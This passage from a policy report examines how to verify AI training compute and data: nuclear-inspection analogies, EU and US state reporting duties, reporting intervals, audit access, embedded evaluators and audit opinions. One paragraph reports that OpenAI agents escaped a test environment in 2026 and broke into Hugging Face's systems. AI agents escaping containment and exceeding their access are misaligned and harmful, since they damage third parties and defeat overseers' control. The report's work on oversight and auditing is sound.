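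This is why the border hold is a better example for AI than the yearly pesticide report. A regulator could let a developer train the model while the auditor works, but allow release only after the agreed checks. Such a hold would not cover the developer's internal use of the model or theft of the weights before release.

### Defenders and critics of the nuclear analogy

Defenders of the comparison with nuclear inspection begin with hardware, because frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and use a great deal of power. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are physical assets and thus easier to control than data or algorithms. They conclude that AI agreements resembling earlier ones on similarly sensitive technologies, such as civil nuclear energy, are about as verifiable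 as those were. This conclusion covers agreements to share knowledge or chips, if the state sharing them can tolerate the risk of misuse.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres and gives historical precedents for each. The methods range from those that need little or no help from the suspected state to inspections it permits and rules built into hardware. Defenders can also argue that nuclear verification did not have to be perfect, or even mature, to be useful. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. The staff required may also be modest. Shavit estimated that the whole world would need 232 chip inspectors, fewer than the number of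 inspectors the IAEA already employed.

Critics reply that chips are not comparable to enriched uranium, which is dangerous in itself. A chip is only a tool, and what it produces can be copied. The nuclear threshold also rests on physics, so eight kilograms of plutonium will be as significant in twenty years as it is now, whereas the significance of 10^26 FLOP will change.

War on the Rocks adds two objections. The first follows the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe in contrasting missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. A training cluster is as visible as a silo, but like the fermenter it mixes permitted and forbidden work. The second objection concerns motives. Some arms-control agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable. A state that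 believes a lead in AI could become permanent has much less reason to accept inspectors, however effective they might be. The article therefore regards the analogy as useful for method but not for strategy.

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify rules on what data centres compute, although five years of serious effort might change that. They call the problem fundamentally new because one state has to make credible claims about computations that another state cannot see. The analogy with existing monitoring systems is strongest for registers, seals and inspections of chips, and helps little with the data and models inside them.

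### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. According to War on the Rocks, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed on procedures and wording, and the talks for a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one type that required intrusive inspection.

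Suppose seismometers recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, and five of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 28% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Seven is clearly better for detection, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy, and no statistical rule makes 55% sufficient and 28% insufficient. According to War on the Rocks, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty the government should accept.

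The article draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because a state has to reveal enough to show that it complies, but what it reveals may help an adversary in a later war. This dilemma is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building, as they do in a data centre. To check a limit on training, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they run. The answers could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, which sites serve its military and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

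Giving the inspector less detail may not be enough to protect sensitive information. War on the Rocks warns that a series of totals can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that outages can reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. An adversary can combine such figures with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring, and can store them until it has better software to analyse them. Advances in AI that help auditors recognise forbidden training runs also help spies learn from the records of permitted runs.

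The main reply is to have a machine check the secret evidence and give inspectors only the result. Harack and colleagues propose putting simple verification devices in each data centre and sending their evidence to a separate data centre that both sides have checked. This shared site could test the evidence against the rules without showing it to either side. Cankaya's sealed environment does the same on a smaller scale, inside the developer's own building. If such a system works, a state could accept seventy checks instead of seven without letting inspectors see ten times as much, which would change the 1963 bargain.

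A War on the Rocks article calls for such systems to be "filterable", so that the inspected side can verify for itself what the system collected, kept and passed on. The article considers it conjecture whether anyone can build this for frontier computing in a form that withstands a major power's intelligence services. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, but they also expect it to take years.

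Even a sealed system has to release its verdicts, and their timing can reveal when a developer trains. A yearly verdict would reveal very little about this, but it could arrive up to a year after a fleet of 100,000 chips crossed the European threshold, which such a fleet would do in less than three days.

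## Reporting duties, reporting cycles and the auditors who sign

As of December 2026, the law requires developers to report very little about the compute and data behind their models. Hardly anyone outside the companies checks what they do report.

### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers name their large public datasets and state whether they used licensed data, their own users' data or text written by other models. They give the amount of data only in broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens would fall into the same range as a corpus a thousand times smaller.

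For data collected from the web, large providers list the 10% of domains that supplied the most content, and small and medium-sized providers list the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. The list does not give an amount for each domain, so readers cannot calculate a source's share of the tokens from it. A site that supplied only a few hundred poisoned documents would almost certainly not appear on it.

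Providers publish the summary when they put the model on the European market. If they later train the model on more data, they have to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish it. According to the Act's recitals, the Commission should monitor whether providers meet this duty, but should not assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

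Compute totals go to the Commission and stay confidential. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since providers must estimate the total before the large pretraining run, the two weeks will often start before training does. Most providers must also keep technical documentation of training compute, training time, energy use and the origin of the data, and give it to the Commission on request.

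### What the American states require

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that Californians can use. Before each release or substantial modification, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The law lists 12 items for the summary to cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. It does not appoint anyone to check the summaries, and it sets no penalty of its own.

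California, New York and Illinois also have laws specifically for frontier developers, which apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports these laws require don't have to include the number of operations. Mayer Brown (2025) lists what California's SB 53 requires in the transparency report for a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain almost the same list.

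In all three states, large developers also send a state agency summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature made these summaries confidential, and they are normally due every three months, according to PolicyRisk. New York and Illinois set the same interval unless the developer and the agency agree on a different one.

Serious incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. But the New York and Illinois laws define incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer that discovers pirated books in its corpus, or a run twice as large as it declared, would normally not have to report either.

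Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Under both laws, the statement must list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and include any other information the agency requires. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 note by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new office in New York can also make rules. The agencies might therefore be able to ask for compute totals without a new law, although developers could challenge this in court.

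From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The audit covers whether the developer follows its published safety framework and the law's other transparency rules, but does not specifically cover training inputs.

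| Report | Required content on inputs | Who sees it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | Data sources and largest web domains | The public | Commission monitors it, but not work by work |
| EU notification | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Commission can ask for evidence |
| EU technical documentation | Compute, training time, energy, origin of data | European Commission, on request | Only if the Commission asks |
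| California AB 2013 | 12 items about the datasets | The public | None required |
| State transparency reports | None | The public | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| State summaries of internal risk | None | State agency, in confidence | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by making their compute disclosure part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires. If a developer did the same in Illinois, the disclosure would probably fall under the yearly audit. But the commitment would be easy to withdraw, because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

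### Compliance and enforcement so far

Enforcement has barely begun because most of the duties are new. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. New York's law is not yet in force.

xAI sued at the end of 2025 to stop AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law.

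In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. This did not trigger California's reporting duty because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident too narrowly to cover it (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Errors in a compute total or a dataset list are even less likely to qualify.

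California's SB 53 requires the state to start publishing yearly anonymised reports on incidents and summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as relying on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify them. The law does not yet require verifiable disclosures about compute or data.

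### Reporting intervals and a three-month run

In September 2024, the US export control agency BIS proposed quarterly reports from any company that was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations. The rule would also have covered clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The government never adopted the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. The rule's most useful feature was that it covered planned runs, because the government would have learned about many runs before they started.

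Without such advance notice, the interval between reports strongly affects whether a training run is reported before it finishes. Suppose a run takes 90 days and starts at a random point in the reporting period. The first report to mention the run is due at the end of that period, plus any time the developer needs to prepare the report. The table shows how often the run would finish before that report appeared.

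| Interval | Example | Run ends first, if the report is immediate | Run ends first, if the report takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Workload ledger | 0% | – |
| Two weeks | Dean and Larsen's disclosure | 0% | 0% |
| Three months | State summaries of internal risk | 1% | 34% |
| Six months | Updates to the EU summary | 51% | 67% |
| One year | Illinois audit | 75% | 84% |

Quarterly reports are only just frequent enough to disclose a three-month training run before it ends. If each report arrives a month after the quarter closes, a third of such runs would end before anyone outside the company read about them. A yearly audit can still find errors and check whether the company's controls worked, but it usually comes too late to stop a run.

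Yearly audits also lag behind releases. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so each yearly audit would have to cover about three of them. They recommend different intervals for different subjects, because a company's governance changes slowly while evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date quickly. However, more frequent audits disrupt development and safety teams.

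An auditor of inputs could review the chip register and the company's procedures once a year, but would need workload records much more often. The developer could log jobs continuously and send the auditor a hash of the log every day, which would take the auditor almost no time.

Dean and Larsen's two-week interval is reasonable for disclosing totals and would produce six or seven reports during a three-month run. A regulator could receive the totals every two weeks and publish them some months later to avoid revealing when a company trains.

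### Reports triggered by events

Even two weeks between reports can be too long for a large fleet. In that time, the 100,000 chips in the worked balance could finish almost five runs at the European threshold. Regular reports should therefore come with immediate notices when a large run starts, when a threshold is crossed, and when the model is released.

The most important notice is the one filed before the first training step. In it, the developer would report the planned compute, the sites and the chips, and provide hashes of the code and the fixed datasets. As the run proceeds, the auditor could then select steps to replay. To keep the number of notices manageable, this duty might apply only to runs that the developer expects to exceed a tenth of the legal threshold.

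When a run crosses a threshold, the developer should report it within a day or so, even if it had predicted the crossing. Comparing the actual date with the predicted one is an easy way to check the compute estimate. If a run reaches 10^25 FLOP in half the expected time, the developer may be using chips it did not declare.

At release, the developer would submit the final totals for compute and data, including those used in reinforcement learning. The New York and Illinois laws also tie their transparency reports to release, which they define as making the model available to a third party. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing such a report. Extensive internal use should trigger the same report as release.

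Event notices cannot replace regular totals, because a developer that hides a run will not report its start. The two-weekly balance covers all chips, whether or not the developer has announced a run. Brundage and colleagues similarly combine periodic audits, reviews after major events and automated monitoring. They also want each audit conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses automatically when one changes.

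### What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to file a document called an S-1. Anthropic's filing gives figures for its compute spending, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) analyses:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
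| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

About two thirds of the 2026 spending therefore went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That share is close to the 66% for capabilities work in Dean and Larsen's example, but the two are not comparable because Anthropic's figure also includes safety research and other internal work.

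The filing does not show how Anthropic divides its compute between training, research and internal use. It names four families of chips but not the share or power consumption of each. The figures are in dollars, which makes them hard to convert into compute. If Anthropic had spent the $5.93 billion entirely on H100s at an assumed price of $2 to $3 an hour, it would have bought 2.0 to 3.0 billion chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is between 2.8 × 10^27 and 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The uncertainty about the price alone is equivalent to 14 training runs at the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

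A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14–21 million at the same prices, or around 0.2% of the half-year compute bill. A financial auditor could reasonably treat an error of that size as immaterial, even though the run would reach the European threshold.

The list of suppliers is more useful to an auditor than the spending figures. According to Tom's Hardware, the filing describes large contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda and AMD. The auditor could ask each supplier to confirm what it delivered and where. Payments would be weaker evidence of use, because Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. The filing also mentions other deals without describing them.

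A major advantage of financial reports over reports under the state AI laws is that companies face greater liability for false statements. Investors can sue a company over a material false statement in an S-1, generally without proving that it was deliberate. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in early 2026. Dean and Larsen therefore want compute disclosures to move into financial reports, or under a regulation with serious penalties, as soon as possible. They expect the prospect of liability would make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully themselves.

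### Who can sign

An auditor can only vouch for what the available evidence supports. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, published in January 2026, are meant to tell readers of an audit how much that is. AAL-1, the best of current practice, is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and it relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

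An audit's assurance level limits which claims about inputs the auditor can sign. At AAL-2, an auditor could state that the ledger agrees with the invoices, logs and contracts the auditor examined. Ruling out a carefully hidden training run would require AAL-4, which is not yet feasible.

State lawmakers have started to regulate who may work as an AI auditor. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A companion law, SB 813, requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. Until standards exist, an entry in California's register will show that an auditor is allowed to work in the state, but not necessarily that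 it can replay a training run or reconcile a compute ledger.

Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. An audit of inputs would also need people who know data-centre operations, sampling and copyright licences. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team.

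A company's internal auditors could do some of the routine work. They report directly to the board and can have continuous access to logs that the company would not send outside. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to make the board or a similar body responsible for assurance about their risk management. An outside auditor could test a sample of the internal auditors' checks but should still draw its own samples, because the internal auditors are company employees.

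On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. Auditors could use this pledge to ask for compute and data records, but companies can legally refuse.

### Embedded evaluators

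In a 12 September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies to verify a slowdown. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would also expand outside access (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

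Permanent access would suit an audit of inputs particularly well, because an evaluator who is present when a run starts can collect the hashes, watch the scheduler and ask an engineer about a strange entry the same day. Chiodo considers access to people more important than access to documents, because even a million documents can be useless to an auditor if nobody explains them.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company may become too close to the people they assess. Chiodo warns that they will make friends among the staff, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". One remedy would be to replace the evaluators regularly and have a second team, based outside the company, draw the random samples and sign the opinion.

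### Pay and working conditions

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to companies. NPR notes that the two firms' press releases do not mention this potential conflict of interest. The Illinois law prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this kind of partnership would count. The law allows the developer to pay the auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the results.

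Under this rule, auditors still have an incentive to please a client who may hire them again next year. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for public disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors.

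Auditors can depend on AI companies for more than money. METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this free use and its access to unreleased models create an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

Evaluators also have little control over their schedules. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, received four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to the evaluators' voluntary standard, AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In four eight-hour days, one auditor could read about 380 documents from a training corpus at five minutes each. Even if none contained a violation, the auditor could be 95% confident only that less than 0.8% of the documents in the corpus did.

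The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was not much longer. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

In experiments, Goyal and colleagues varied how much access, data and compute a simulated auditor had. More data and compute could sometimes make up for less access, but access mattered most for detecting manipulated answers. None of the experiments concerned training inputs, so the results are only a loose guide here. Still, a contract that grants access without computing time would be of little use for replaying a training run.

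### Redaction

Under the Illinois law, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has seen the full figures.

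Anthropic plans to keep a similar right to redact its embedded evaluators' reports, but Amodei says it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". For an audit of inputs, the parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which results always stay public, which might include the verdict, the share of compute and data that the audit covered, and the number of unresolved items. The report could then give total compute as a range and still show whether the developer complied.

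### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who can talk to them without fear of losing their jobs. This became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI believe the company used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property.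 In an open letter, the three warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the breach of trust went beyond what their letter mentions and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors and is finalising contracts with them.

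The public evidence does not show which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation and the researchers say they received no written reasons. Either way, staff need to know what they may tell an auditor. An audit agreement could name the employees who answer questions and the kinds of information they may share, and require the company to tell the auditor if it removes one of those employees during the audit.

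Illinois protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of its AI law to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act on them. Private auditors are not among the listed recipients, even if the law itself requires the audit.

### The parts of an audit opinion

Illinois' list of what an audit report must contain is a useful starting point. The auditor has to state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and set out the methods and the type of information reviewed. The report also names the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. Brundage and colleagues would add the assurance level. For an opinion on training inputs, the auditor should also report refused access, unresolved items and corrections. An invented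 example for a limit of 10^26 FLOP might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | All training of one model from 1 March to 31 May at three sites, at AAL-2 |
| Access refused | Messages from customers whose contracts forbid storage |
| Findings | 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with an uncertainty of 5 × 10^24 |
| Unresolved items | 1.2 million chip-hours with missing logs |
| Records | Ledger, data order, code and selected checkpoints, with their hashes |
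| Corrections | Replaces the April total, which left out a restarted job |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained chip-hours could have contributed at most 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if all of them belonged to this run and the measurement error was at its upper bound, the total would be about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor can therefore conclude that the run stayed below the limit. The statement should include this calculation along with the figures for sampling and coverage.

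If a developer refuses an auditor access, the refusal should affect the form of the auditor's opinion. Financial auditors can approve the accounts, approve them except for specified matters, reject them, or decline to give an opinion. Suppose a developer barred the auditor from one site with 1,000 known chips. Those chips could have added about 3 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days at 40% utilisation, so the auditor could still give an opinion on compliance with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, with an exception for that site. But if nobody outside the company knew how many chips the site had, the auditor should decline to give an opinion.

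The auditor and the developer also need to agree how long to keep the evidence. Illinois requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Signatories of the EU's code of practice keep their model documentation for ten years after the model enters the market. These documents are of little help if the developer deletes the training records, because a later auditor could read the old conclusions but could not replay any training steps. For at least as long as it keeps the report, the developer should therefore also keep the ledger, the data or a way to reconstruct it, and enough checkpoints for a replay. If it trains a new model from the old one, the period should start again.

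Some errors will be found only after publication. New York and Illinois allow developers to amend their incident reports but do not require it. Illinois can, however, fine a developer $1,000 for every day it fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement. For compute and data, both the developer and the auditor should have a duty to correct errors. The corrected version should show the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change, and state whether the verdict still holds. The old version should remain available, because several corrections together can reveal a bias that one alone would not. If nearly all of them raise the compute total, the auditor should examine the developer's counting method.
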